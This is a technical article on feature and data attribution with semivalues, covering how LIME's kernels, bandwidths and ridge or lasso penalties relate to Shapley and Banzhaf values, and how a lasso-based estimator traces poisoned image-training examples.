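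To explain this, they define a safety margin. They consider pairs of players where i beats j by at least τ on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the values of u, measured as a Euclidean distance, that can tie or reverse the ranking of at least one such pair. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues. With thirty players, the Shapley value's margin is about 20 times that of removal, and the Banzhaf value's is about 16,000 times that of removal. (The printed margins are all too large by a factor of √2. For removal, for example, lowering one value by τ/2 and raising another by τ/2 already produces a tie. The ratios are unaffected.)

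Intuitively, an adversary does the most damage by disturbing the coalitions with the most weight, and when all weights are equal, no coalition is a better target than another. But the theorem covers only pairs in which one player is ahead at every coalition size, and without noise all semivalues rank those pairs the same way. It doesn't apply to "delicious" and "penny", where the leader changes with coalition size.

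The practical benefits were less uniform than the rank correlations suggest. When Wang and Jia used the scores to decide how often each example appeared in training, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, alone or tied, on 11 of 13 datasets. Some leads were tiny. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy was 74.5% with Banzhaf and 74.0% with Shapley, with standard errors of almost three points. For finding mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value came first on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

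Li and Yu compared the Banzhaf value (p = ½) with the rest of the product-kernel family. On 19 of 20 datasets, some other p gave more consistent rankings. They tried 21 values of p and reported the best for each dataset, so a narrow win over p = ½ means little, but some gaps were large. On a gas-sensor dataset, the rank correlation was 0.96 at p = 0.05 and 0.73 at p = ½. The Banzhaf value still beat the Shapley value on all 20 datasets. Part of that lead may reflect sampling error, since Li and Yu estimated the two values by different methods from the same number of model evaluations.

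They also show in theory why the best p varies. In their model, the noise in u(S) is a product of independent random factors, one for each player, and a player's factor has one variance when the player is present and another when it is absent. If a player's two factors are uncorrelated, the most robust semivalue is the product-kernel score with

p = (variance when absent) / (variance when absent + variance when present)

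When the variances are equal, the best p is ½, which gives the Banzhaf value. If presence is three times as noisy as absence, the best p is ¼, which shifts weight towards smaller, less noisy coalitions. However, the most robust p was not always the most useful. For detecting wrong labels, p = 0.05 worked best on 13 of the 20 datasets, often ones where a different p gave the most consistent rankings.

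A score can also be sensitive to the choice of u. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked training examples by their effect on accuracy and then by their effect on the F1-score, another common measure of classifier performance. The two rankings agreed more closely under Banzhaf than under Shapley on seven of eight datasets. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, the rank correlation was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley. The exception was the Pol dataset, with 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* reports that Banzhaf rankings hardly depend on how one handles very small training sets, which get little weight under Banzhaf. But they are about as unstable as Shapley rankings under monotone transformations of the utility. Switching from probabilities to log-odds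 is such a transformation, so Banzhaf's equal weights are unlikely to make that choice harmless in feature attribution.

Liu and colleagues cite robustness as a reason to use Banzhaf values for explaining predictions too. The evidence from noisy training only partly applies here, because a trained classifier normally gives the same output each time for the same partly grey photograph, so the exact game has no noise. Noise does arise when the replacement rule fills in missing parts with random draws.

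### The case for single contributions

The advantage of removal and inclusion is that they require few model evaluations. For thirty superpixels, either score can be computed exactly with 31 evaluations, whereas Shapley and Banzhaf values generally have to be estimated from a sample. Removal also shows what would happen to the prediction without a given part, which people often want to know.

Together, the inclusion and removal scores can show how much the choice of kernel matters. In a game with diminishing returns, a player's marginal contributions never increase as the coalition grows, so inclusion is the largest, removal is the smallest, and every semivalue lies between them. If contributions never decrease, as in the bicycle game, the order is reversed. The wheels' Banzhaf value of 10 and Shapley value of 11 lie between their inclusion score of 4 and their removal score of 22. For thirty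 superpixels, computing both limits takes 62 evaluations. The limits are not valid when a player's contributions rise in some places and fall in others.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, use the same comparison to study the selection of training data. Choosing the examples with the highest Shapley or Banzhaf values treats u as additive. For utilities with diminishing returns, they measure the departure from additivity by the curvature, 1 minus the smallest ratio of removal to inclusion contribution among the examples. When the curvature is 0, the utility is additive and all semivalues agree. When it is 1, at least one example that is valuable alone adds nothing to the rest, and a ranking by individual scores may select several copies of the same information.

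## What LIME's own exponential kernel computes

By default, LIME uses an exponential kernel rather than equal weights or the Shapley kernel. The exponential kernel gives more weight to coalitions closer to the full input. The meaning of the coefficients depends on how the software measures distance, on the bandwidth, and on how often each coalition is sampled. With many samples, a coalition's weight in the fit is its kernel value multiplied by the probability of drawing it. LIME's separate versions for images, text and tables return different kinds of score.

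### The settings in the software

LIME's official documentation gives cosine distance and a bandwidth of 0.25 as the defaults for images. For tables, it gives Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, state the full formula for the weight:

exp(−distance² / (2 × bandwidth²))

The factor of 2 is easy to miss in the code because it is written as a square root. DIANNA, a library that builds on LIME's fitting routine, computes the square root of exp(−distance² / bandwidth²) in *Source code for lime_timeseries*, which equals exp(−distance² / (2 × bandwidth²)).

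The cosine distance between two lists of numbers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. LIME compares a list of d ones, which stands for the full input, with a list that has a one for each part still in place and a zero for each part removed. If k parts remain, the cosine is √(k/d), so the weight of an image is

exp(−8 × (1 − √(k/d))²)

LIME uses the same kernel for text, although the settings look different. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), the software multiplies the cosine distance by 100 and sets the bandwidth to 25, and the two changes cancel out.

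| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | cosine | cosine × 100 | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth | 0.25 | 25 | 0.75√d |
| Weight with half the parts left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight with no parts left | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |
| Random draws | keep each part with probability 1/2 | remove a random number of words, from 1 to d | keep each feature in its original range with probability 1/4 |
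| Samples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

### Conflicting descriptions of the image kernel

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proposes a more stable variant of LIME and gives the original image kernel as exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of removed parts and σ is 0.25. Under this formula, an image with 10 of its 20 parts removed has a weight of exp(−160), or about 10^−70. LIME's software gives the same image a weight of 0.50. Most random images have about half their parts removed, so the formula in *GLIME* makes nearly all samples irrelevant, while under the software's kernel they dominate the fit. The paper's explanation of LIME's instability relies on those tiny weights.

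The removal count probably comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' original paper. *02 understanding lime*, a set of notes on that paper, gives its kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), with cosine distance as an example for text and Euclidean distance for images. The squared Euclidean distance between two on/off lists is the number of places where they differ, so counting removed parts is a fair reading of the paper. But the value 0.25 comes from the software, which pairs it with cosine distance. The image section of the documentation describes the kernel as taking Euclidean distances but then lists cosine as the default.

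Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use cosine distance but write the kernel as exp(−distance²/σ²), with σ² = 0.25 for images. The software's setting corresponds to σ² = 0.125. With their setting, an image with half its features removed gets a weight of 0.71. For text, they set σ² to 25 without multiplying the distance by 100, which makes all the weights nearly equal.

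Other packages use different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps LIME's image explainer but sets the bandwidth to 25. With LIME's default cosine distance, which never exceeds 1 here, every weight would be above 0.999 and the fit would return almost exactly the Banzhaf values. DEEL-AI's implementation defaults to Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 45, and its documentation warns that a bandwidth unsuited to the input size can push all similarities close to zero. Two LIME explanations may therefore contain different scores even for the same model, parts and replacement rule.

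### Counting removed parts gives a product kernel

The kernel that Tan and colleagues describe is easy to interpret, because each removed part multiplies the weight by the same factor, e^(−1/σ²). In the product kernel p^|S| (1−p)^(d−|S|), each removal multiplies the weight by (1−p)/p. The two kernels agree, up to a constant, when

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

Tan and colleagues use this equivalence to draw images with the right probabilities instead of weighting them afterwards. The equivalence also means that an unpenalised fit with an intercept returns weighted Banzhaf values. At σ = 1, p is about 0.73. At σ = 0.25, p is about one part in nine million below 1, and the scores in the bicycle game match the removal contributions of 22, 20 and 12 to within 0.00001.

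However, Tan and colleagues write their linear model without an intercept, which changes the result. At σ = 0.25 nearly all the weight is on the full photograph, so the coefficients have to add up to its value of 24. The best fit then subtracts 10 from each removal score, giving coefficients of 12, 10 and 2.

The software's cosine kernel isn't a product kernel, because the factor by which removing a part changes the weight depends on how many parts are already gone. In an image with 20 parts, removing the first lowers the weight by about 0.5%, while removing the last lowers the remaining weight by about 96%.

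### Wide and narrow bandwidths

Lin and colleagues study an unpenalised fit with the cosine kernel at extreme bandwidths. If the bandwidth is very large, every coalition has a weight close to 1, and the coefficients approach the Banzhaf values. If it is very small, they argue, the coefficients approach the removal contributions, but they support this claim with calculations and do not prove it.

The argument is the same as for the product kernel when p is close to 1. As the bandwidth shrinks, the weights of coalitions missing two or more parts become negligible relative to π(d−1), so only coalitions missing at most one part determine the coefficients.

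This limit is far from the default setting. With 20 parts and a bandwidth of 0.01, the 190 coalitions with two parts missing together have less than a thousandth of the weight of the 20 coalitions with one part missing. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, they have more than nine times the weight of those 20.

Lin and colleagues computed the matrix that turns the 2^d values of u into LIME coefficients and subtracted the corresponding matrix for Banzhaf values. They measured the difference by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With 10, 15, 20 and 25 features, the norm was close to zero at all the bandwidths they took to be LIME's defaults.

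This is weak evidence that the scores are nearly Banzhaf values, because every entry of the Banzhaf matrix is close to zero. With 20 features, the matrix has a norm of about 0.009, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would also seem to agree with it. The calculation also assumes that every coalition is equally likely to be drawn, which is true of LIME for images but not for text or tables.

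A better comparison is how each version of LIME divides a t-player interaction with a dividend of 1. Once the weights include the sampling probabilities, the difference formula for size-only kernels gives how much more a member of the interaction receives than an irrelevant player.

| Lead of a member over an irrelevant player | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
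| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Images, default, 30 parts | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Text, default, long text | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Text, very large bandwidth, long text | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Tables, default, 10 features | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Lin and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for images with many parts, but not for text or tables.

### Images

Image LIME comes close to the Banzhaf values because most of its random images keep about half their parts, and the kernel's weights vary little within that range. The agreement improves as the number of parts grows. A member of a pair leads by 0.57 with 10 parts, 0.53 with 30 and 0.51 with 60. Garreau and Mardaoui observed an average of about 60 superpixels in one set of photographs.

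The kernel has a strong effect even when there are only a few parts. In the bicycle game, the default settings give about 15.2 for the wheels, 13.2 for the frame and 6.6 for the saddle. Each score lies between the part's Banzhaf value (10, 8 and 3) and its removal contribution (22, 20 and 12). The scores are close to those from a product kernel that includes each part about 74% of the time.

Garreau and Mardaoui derived the exact coefficients that image LIME approaches, without a penalty, as the number of samples grows. Each part's coefficient combines the weighted average output over all samples with the averages over samples where that part is visible and where each other part is visible. The multipliers depend only on the number of parts and the bandwidth. As the bandwidth goes to infinity, the formula reduces to

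2 × (mean output with the part visible − overall mean output)

This equals the Banzhaf value, by the same relation as for RISE with p = ½.

Garreau and Mardaoui also tested the theory on a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape is spread over t superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(t−1), the Banzhaf share of a t-player interaction. Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples each and the default penalty, agreed well with the predictions. They point out that the coefficient halves even when only a tiny piece of the shape falls into a second superpixel.

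For a model that is linear in the pixels, the bandwidth has no effect because the game is additive. A superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the original and replacement values. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its own average colour. A patch of uniform blue sky hardly changes, so its coefficient is close to zero even if the classifier relies on it.

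Some real networks are close enough to linear for this formula to be useful. Garreau and Mardaoui approximated networks by averaging their gradients along a straight path from the original image to the replacement, as in integrated gradients. They then compared the five highest-scoring superpixels under this approximation with LIME's top five. The overlap, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a much larger image classifier. Picking superpixels at random would give about 0.05.

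### Text

In text LIME, the players are the distinct words of a document, and removing a word deletes all its occurrences. LIME first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then chooses which ones. A version is therefore as likely to keep two words as to keep half of them. If independent coin flips decided which words to keep, almost all versions of a long text would keep about half.

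A large bandwidth therefore does not turn text LIME into a Banzhaf method. Mardaoui and Garreau's closed-form results imply that, in a long text with a very large bandwidth, the coefficient of a word in a t-word interaction exceeds that of an irrelevant word by about 6/((t+1)(t+2)). For three words this difference is 0.30, between the Banzhaf share of 0.25 and the Shapley share of 0.33. The default bandwidth puts more weight on nearly complete texts and raises the difference to 0.43, above both shares.

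The sampling also always removes at least one word, so it never draws the complete text. This can distort the scores badly in short texts. If the values of the bicycle game came from a three-word text, the default settings would give scores of about 7.5, 5.5 and −1.1 in the limit of many samples. The third word gets a negative score although it never lowers u, because it contributes only in the complete text, which is never sampled. The problem diminishes in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, with a large bandwidth, words that don't affect the model receive scores that shrink in proportion to 1/d.

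The choice of bandwidth can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one experiment, with the same model and document, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, on the scale where the default is 0.25.

A single interaction can reverse the sign of a word's score when the kernel width changes. Suppose a word adds 1 point on its own but has an interaction dividend of −1.5 with another word. In a long text, its score at the default bandwidth is about 1 − 1.5 × 0.63 = 0.05. A narrower kernel gives more weight to comparisons in which the other word is present. This raises the multiplier of 0.63, and the score turns negative once the multiplier exceeds two thirds. Both signs correctly describe the word's effect, the positive one in sparser texts and the negative one in nearly complete texts.

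Even a linear text model can produce a game that isn't additive. Mardaoui and Garreau consider models that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The software scales each document's list of values to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. Because of this increase, LIME's coefficient for a word in the large-bandwidth limit is about 1.36 times the product of the word's model weight and its TF-IDF value in the original text. Runs with the default bandwidth agreed closely with this prediction.

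### Tables

Tabular LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal shares of the data. To create a new row, it picks one of the four ranges at random for each feature and draws a value within it. The feature counts as present if the new value falls in the same range as the original value, which happens a quarter of the time.

The squared Euclidean distance is then the number of features that have left their original range, so this kernel really is a product kernel. With the sampling probabilities included, each feature is present with an effective probability of

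p = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−1/(2 × bandwidth²)))

With 10 features and the default bandwidth, p is about 0.27, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of features grows. An unpenalised fit therefore returns weighted Banzhaf values that mostly measure what a feature contributes when about three quarters of the others have changed range. The general formula in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* agrees with this, although the paper gives the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) instead of the documented 0.75√d, which would change p only from 0.27 to 0.26 with 10 features.

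Plain Banzhaf values require p = 1/2, which corresponds to a bandwidth of about 0.67 for any number of features. The default for 10 features is 2.4, and a larger bandwidth moves p further from 1/2. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that a feature's score can also be zero at a particular bandwidth. For example, a feature that adds 1 point on its own but has a dividend of −3 with another feature scores 1 − 3p, which is zero when p = 1/3.

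The game differs from one in which features are removed. A present feature stays within its original range, but its exact value can vary, so the value of the full coalition is the model's average output over the ranges that contain the original row, rather than its prediction for that row. An absent feature always takes a value from one of the other three ranges, so the average without that feature excludes its original range.

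These differences can be the same for two inputs that get opposite predictions. Suppose a bank's model returns 1 for incomes above $50,000 and 0 otherwise, and that one of LIME's ranges runs from $40,000 to $60,000, with two ranges below it and one above. If half the values drawn in this range exceed $50,000, the average output is 1/2 when income is present. When income is absent, the average is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. Income therefore scores 1/6 both for an applicant who earns $55,000 and for one who earns $45,000, although the model accepts the first and rejects the second.

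A removal game that replaces a missing income with a draw from all four ranges would distinguish the two applicants. The average output without the income is (0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 3/8. The applicant with $55,000 scores 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and the applicant with $45,000 scores 0 − 3/8 = −3/8. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also describes how explanations stay the same while a row remains within its ranges and can change completely when it crosses a boundary.

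LIME draws features independently, even if they are strongly correlated in the data, so some of its rows may combine values that never occur together. For categorical features, it draws values according to their frequency in the training data and counts a feature as present if the value matches the original. If 90% of the training rows have the original value, the feature is present in about 90% of the samples. Any other feature that interacts with it then gets about 90% of the dividend from their interaction, but would get very little if the original value were rare.

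### Why no bandwidth gives Shapley values

The Shapley kernel gives a coalition and its complement the same weight, but image LIME gives more weight to the larger of the two at any finite bandwidth. At the default bandwidth, the scores in the bicycle game add up to 35 instead of 24. An infinite bandwidth would remove this imbalance, but it yields Banzhaf values, which are guaranteed to match the Shapley values only in games with at most two players.

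Text LIME spreads its samples evenly over coalition sizes, which brings it closer to the Shapley value, but its kernel again gives larger coalitions more weight. An infinite bandwidth gives each sampled size the same total weight, whereas the Shapley kernel gives the smallest and largest sizes more than the middle ones. Text LIME also never samples the full text, so the fit cannot constrain the scores to add up to u(D) − u(∅).

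For tabular data, the bandwidth changes only p, and each member of a t-player interaction receives p^(t−1) of the dividend. Matching the Shapley value would require a p of 0.5 for pairs but about 0.58 for triples.

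## What regularisation does to the coefficients

The fit returns Shapley values, Banzhaf values or single marginal contributions only when it has no penalty Ω. LIME's software adds a ridge penalty by default, and KernelSHAP can use a lasso to select which features get a score. With a penalty, the kernel determines how far each coefficient shrinks as well as how interactions are divided.

The effect of regularisation depends on the penalty strength λ relative to the total weight of the errors. To make values of λ comparable, the formulas for equal weights and product kernels assume that the coalition weights sum to 1, so the fit minimises an average squared error plus the penalty. Ridge adds λ Σ b_i² and lasso adds λ Σ |b_i|. Neither penalises the intercept.

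### Equal weights

With equal weights, the centred columns of the regression are uncorrelated, and each has variance ¼. Let B_i be player i's Banzhaf value. Using b_i instead of B_i raises the average squared error by ¼(b_i − B_i)², whatever the other coefficients are. The penalised problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each player:

- Ridge minimises ¼(b_i − B_i)² + λb_i², so b_i = B_i / (1 + 4λ).
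- Lasso minimises ¼(b_i − B_i)² + λ|b_i|, so b_i lies 2λ closer to zero than B_i, or at zero if B_i is smaller than 2λ in size.

| Fit to the bicycle game | Wheels | Frame | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Ridge, λ = ¼ | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Lasso, λ = 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Ridge divides all scores by the same number, so their ranking and ratios stay the same and a dummy still gets zero. Multiplying by 1 + 4λ restores the original scores. Lasso loses information permanently, because it gives the saddle zero, the same score as a dummy, although the saddle adds 12 points to the wheels and frame.

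Lasso also violates additivity. Suppose a part has a Banzhaf value of 3 for one model and 7 for another. With λ = 2, its lasso scores are 0 and 3, which average 1.5. If we average the two models' outputs before fitting, the part's Banzhaf value is 5 and its lasso score is 1.

The units of u matter for lasso but not for ridge. With λ = 0.01, lasso removes every part worth less than 0.02, which is two percentage points if u is a probability but only 0.02 percentage points if u is the same probability written as a percentage.

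### Product kernels

Li and Yu give the corresponding formulas for every product kernel. When each player is present with probability p, each column has variance v = p(1−p). Ridge multiplies the weighted Banzhaf values by v / (v + λ), and lasso moves them towards zero by λ / (2v). The variance is largest at p = ½, so a given penalty shrinks coefficients least under equal weights. With λ = ¼, the wheels' score changes as follows:

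| p | Without penalty | Ridge factor | With ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 19.12 | 0.265 | 5.06 |
| 0.99 | 21.70 | 0.038 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 21.97 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

As p approaches 1, the wheels' coefficient approaches their removal contribution of 22 if the fit has no penalty, but a fixed penalty makes it approach zero. At p = 0.999, almost every coalition contains the wheels, so the intercept can account for nearly all of their effect, and setting their coefficient close to zero reduces accuracy only slightly. A penalised fit therefore yields removal contributions only if λ shrinks faster than 1 − p.

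The same shrinkage occurs in additive games, where the kernel does not affect the coefficients unless there is a penalty. Ridge with λ = ¼ halves every coefficient under equal weights, but reduces each one by almost three quarters at p = 0.9.

### The Shapley constraints

If the fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly, the sum of the scores is fixed. A ridge penalty then makes the scores more equal instead of shrinking them all toward zero.

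Take the Shapley kernel with its finite weights as given earlier, 1 / [d × C(d−2, s−1)] for a coalition of size s. Suppose we change the Shapley values φ_i to other scores b_i with the same sum. Over all coalitions of size s, the squared changes in the model's estimates add up to C(d−2, s−1) × Σ (b_i − φ_i)². The kernel cancels the binomial coefficient, so each of the d − 1 middle sizes contributes Σ (b_i − φ_i)² / d. The weighted error therefore rises by c × Σ (b_i − φ_i)², with c = (d−1)/d. Adding the ridge penalty and minimising gives

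b_i = m + (φ_i − m) × c / (c + λ)

where m is the mean of the Shapley values. In the bicycle game, m is 8 and c is 2/3. With λ = 2/3, each score's distance from the mean halves, and (11, 9, 4) becomes (9.5, 8.5, 6). As λ grows, all three scores approach 8.

Ridge regularisation can give credit to a dummy player. In the three-player game that pays 1 when players 1 and 2 are both present, the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0. Ridge with λ = 2/3 changes them to 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. The scores still add up to 1, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

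If the finite weights are rescaled to sum to 1, c becomes 1 / [2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−1))]. This rescaling applies when software draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and averages their errors. c is then 1/3 for three players but about 0.13 for thirty, so the same λ pulls the scores closer together in a larger game.

Lasso has no effect under these constraints if every Shapley value is zero or positive. The absolute values of the scores then add up to u(D) − u(∅), which is the smallest total possible for scores with that sum. The Shapley values therefore minimise both the error and the penalty, however large λ is, so lasso can't shorten the explanation. If some values are negative, lasso can only cancel them against positive ones. For Shapley values of 11, 9 and −4, a large enough λ gives 9, 7 and 0.

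### Selecting a few parts and refitting

To keep explanations readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K parts to have a score, but comparing every possible selection is slow. With thirty superpixels and K = 6, there are 593,775 selections. They used an approximation called K-LASSO, which has two steps:

1. Lower the lasso penalty from a high value until K coefficients are nonzero.
2. Discard the other parts and fit the remaining K by weighted least squares, without the lasso penalty.

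Refitting removes the shrinkage. With equal weights on all coalitions, lasso selects the K players with the largest Banzhaf values in absolute terms, and the second fit returns those values unchanged because the columns are uncorrelated. For K = 2, the bicycle game gives 10 for the wheels and 8 for the frame, as in the full fit, and only the intercept changes, from −4.5 to −3. Under kernels that make the columns correlated, the remaining scores generally include part of the discarded players' effect.

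Under the Shapley constraints, the remaining players' scores must sum to u(D) − u(∅), so the second fit divides the discarded players' total equally among the remaining players. Dropping the saddle, which has a score of 4, raises the wheels from 11 to 13 and the frame from 9 to 11. The differences between the remaining scores stay correct, but the scores are no longer Shapley values.

Dropping many small contributions can change the remaining coefficients a lot. Suppose ten superpixels have Shapley values of 0.05 each and twenty have 0.02 each. Keeping only the first ten spreads the other twenty's total of 0.4 across them, raising each coefficient to 0.09, nearly twice its Shapley value.

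The l1_reg option in SHAP's KernelExplainer can restrict the fit to selected features, although the SHAP documentation describes the results as Shapley values. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation lists the option's settings. Zero or False disables the selection, and num_features(10) limits the explanation to ten features. The settings "aic" and "bic" choose the penalty with a statistical criterion that trades accuracy against the number of features. A number sets the penalty directly, and "auto" leaves the choice to the software.

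The meaning of "auto" has changed over time. A tutorial for the Contextual AI library reproduces a warning from an old release of SHAP that "auto" would change from a conditional use of AIC to num_features(10) in version 0.29. RAPIDS, which offers a GPU reimplementation, lists "auto" as its default. With num_features(10), at least twenty of the superpixels in a thirty-superpixel image get a score of zero, whatever their Shapley values are. Anyone who needs Shapley values for more than ten features should therefore set l1_reg to False explicitly.

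### GLIME's account of LIME's instability

Running LIME twice on the same image can give different explanations, because each run draws its own random coalitions. Tan and colleagues attribute much of this instability to an interaction between the kernel and the ridge penalty. They analyse a model without an intercept and give an image with m parts removed the weight exp(−m/σ²), whereas LIME uses a cosine kernel by default.

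At σ = 0.25, an image missing one part has a weight of about 10^−7, and an image missing two has a weight of about 10^−14. With 20 parts, only about 2 in 100,000 random images are missing fewer than two. A run with 1,000 samples will usually contain none of them, so the errors have almost no weight in total. The ridge penalty therefore dominates and keeps the coefficients close to zero. Each coefficient is roughly the sum of weight times output over the sampled images that keep the part. The ranking depends on the few sampled images that lost the fewest parts, and these change from run to run.

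Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. They explained the top prediction of ResNet18, an image classifier, with ten random seeds per photograph. They compared the top 20 superpixels from each pair of runs, using the same overlap measure as Garreau and Mardaoui. At σ = 0.25, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Its linear model explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output at σ = 0.25 and 0.5.

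Setting all weights to 1 made the explanations more stable at these bandwidths, while removing the ridge penalty helped only slightly. This suggests that the tiny weights are the main cause of the instability. Even without the penalty, a few images dominate the regression, too few to determine all the coefficients.

Tan and colleagues replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance and kept the bandwidth of 0.25, so their experiments do not show that LIME's default settings have this problem. Under the default cosine kernel, a typical random image has a weight of about 0.5, so 1,000 images have a total weight of about 500. LIME's default ridge strength of 1, applied to the sum of squared errors, then corresponds to λ = 1/500 in the formulas above. With columns of variance close to ¼, this shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%, so instability under the default settings must come mostly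 from the random choice of images.

#### Sampling from the weighted distribution

GLIME is a framework in which users choose the sampling distribution, weights, loss and penalty. It includes LIME and KernelSHAP as special cases. Tan and colleagues' main remedy, GLIME-Binomial, draws images in proportion to their weights and counts them equally. For their kernel, this means keeping each part independently with the probability p given earlier. They also propose GLIME-Gauss, which adds random noise to the input instead of removing parts, so it has no coalitions and returns no semivalue. As the number of samples grows, its unpenalised coefficients approach an average of the model's gradients near the input.

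They report that both methods give stable explanations at σ = 0.25 with 200 to 400 samples. In a separate comparison with ALIME, an earlier variant that measures distances with a neural network, the top-20 overlap with 1,024 samples was:

| σ | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

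A high overlap between runs does not show that a method has found the important superpixels, so the 0.998 is weak evidence of a good explanation. At σ = 0.25, the formula for p gives each superpixel about a one in nine million chance of being removed. If an image has 60 superpixels, there is a 99% chance that 1,024 samples never remove anything. The classifier is then run on the same complete photograph 1,024 times, and the regression has no data to distinguish one superpixel from another. Two runs would agree on the top 20 only because the software breaks ties in the same way. The code may differ from the formula, since exact ties would have given an overlap of 1.

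Whether GLIME-Binomial is equivalent to LIME also depends on the penalty. Moving the weights into the sampling probabilities requires dividing λ by the average weight, as Tan and colleagues do in their derivation. With 20 parts and σ = 0.25, the average weight is about one in a million. LIME with 1,000 samples and a ridge strength of 1 has λ = 0.001 in their notation, so the equivalent penalty for GLIME-Binomial is about 1,000. Leaving the ridge strength at 1 makes the penalty about a million times weaker than that, and the two methods then agree only as the number of samples goes to infinity and both penalties vanish.

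Even the weaker penalty is too strong for this kernel. The variance v is about 10^−7, so ridge with λ = 0.001 shrinks the differences between coefficients to about 0.01% of their unpenalised size. Without an intercept, the scores must still add up to nearly u(D), so the wheels, frame and saddle get about 8 each. At this bandwidth, the unpenalised differences equal the differences between removal contributions, which can be computed exactly with 61 evaluations for 60 superpixels.

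Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs, and conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. The bound for LIME has a factor of 2^(8d) in the main text and 2^(4d) in the appendix. The bounds only state how many samples are enough, so a larger bound for LIME does not prove that LIME needs more. They are also extremely loose. For 20 parts at σ = 0.25, the bound for GLIME-Binomial exceeds 10^34 samples. The low probability of drawing a nearly complete image is better evidence that LIME would converge slowly with this kernel.

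Ten participants in a small study rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's on average. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanations matched their intuition on a scale from 1 to 5, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. For incorrect predictions, they rated how well the explanations helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against 2.33. These ratings measure how plausible or helpful an explanation seems, not how close its coefficients are to any particular semivalue.

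### Fewer evaluations when few players matter

An unpenalised fit with an intercept has d + 1 unknowns, so it needs at least d + 1 evaluations of u. A lasso can work with fewer if most players have little or no effect. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to score training examples, where each evaluation requires training a model on a subset of the data.

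The average marginal effect (AME) averages weighted Banzhaf values over a chosen distribution for p, the probability of including each training example in a subset. It equals the Shapley value when p is uniform between 0 and 1. To estimate the AME, one draws a new p for each subset and includes each example with that probability.

Fitting the usual 0/1 columns to all these subsets together would give the wrong average, because values of p near ½ would have too much influence. Lin and colleagues correct this by coding presence as 1/p and absence as −1/(1−p), up to a common factor. At any fixed p, the average product of this column and u is the expected value of u with the example minus its expected value without it. Each p's weighted Banzhaf value therefore counts equally. The coefficients equal the AME times a known constant, and the fit needs no weighting kernel or constraints.

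Lasso then estimates these coefficients from a small number of subsets. If only k of N examples have a nonzero AME, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k log N rather than N. The proof requires p to stay away from 0 and 1, where the new codes become infinite, so Lin and colleagues estimate Shapley values by drawing p between ε and 1 − ε and accept some bias. For a utility between 0 and 1 that never falls when data are added, they bound the Euclidean distance between the resulting AMEs and the Shapley values by 4ε + 2√(2ε), which is about 0.32 for ε = 0.01.

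They tested the method by poisoning training data to cause particular errors and then searching for the examples or contributors responsible. A statistical filter limited false alarms. The number of models in the table comes from their formula, a constant times k log₂ N.

| Data | Players | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Poison Frogs attack | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
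| CIFAR-10, trigger attack | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger attack, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
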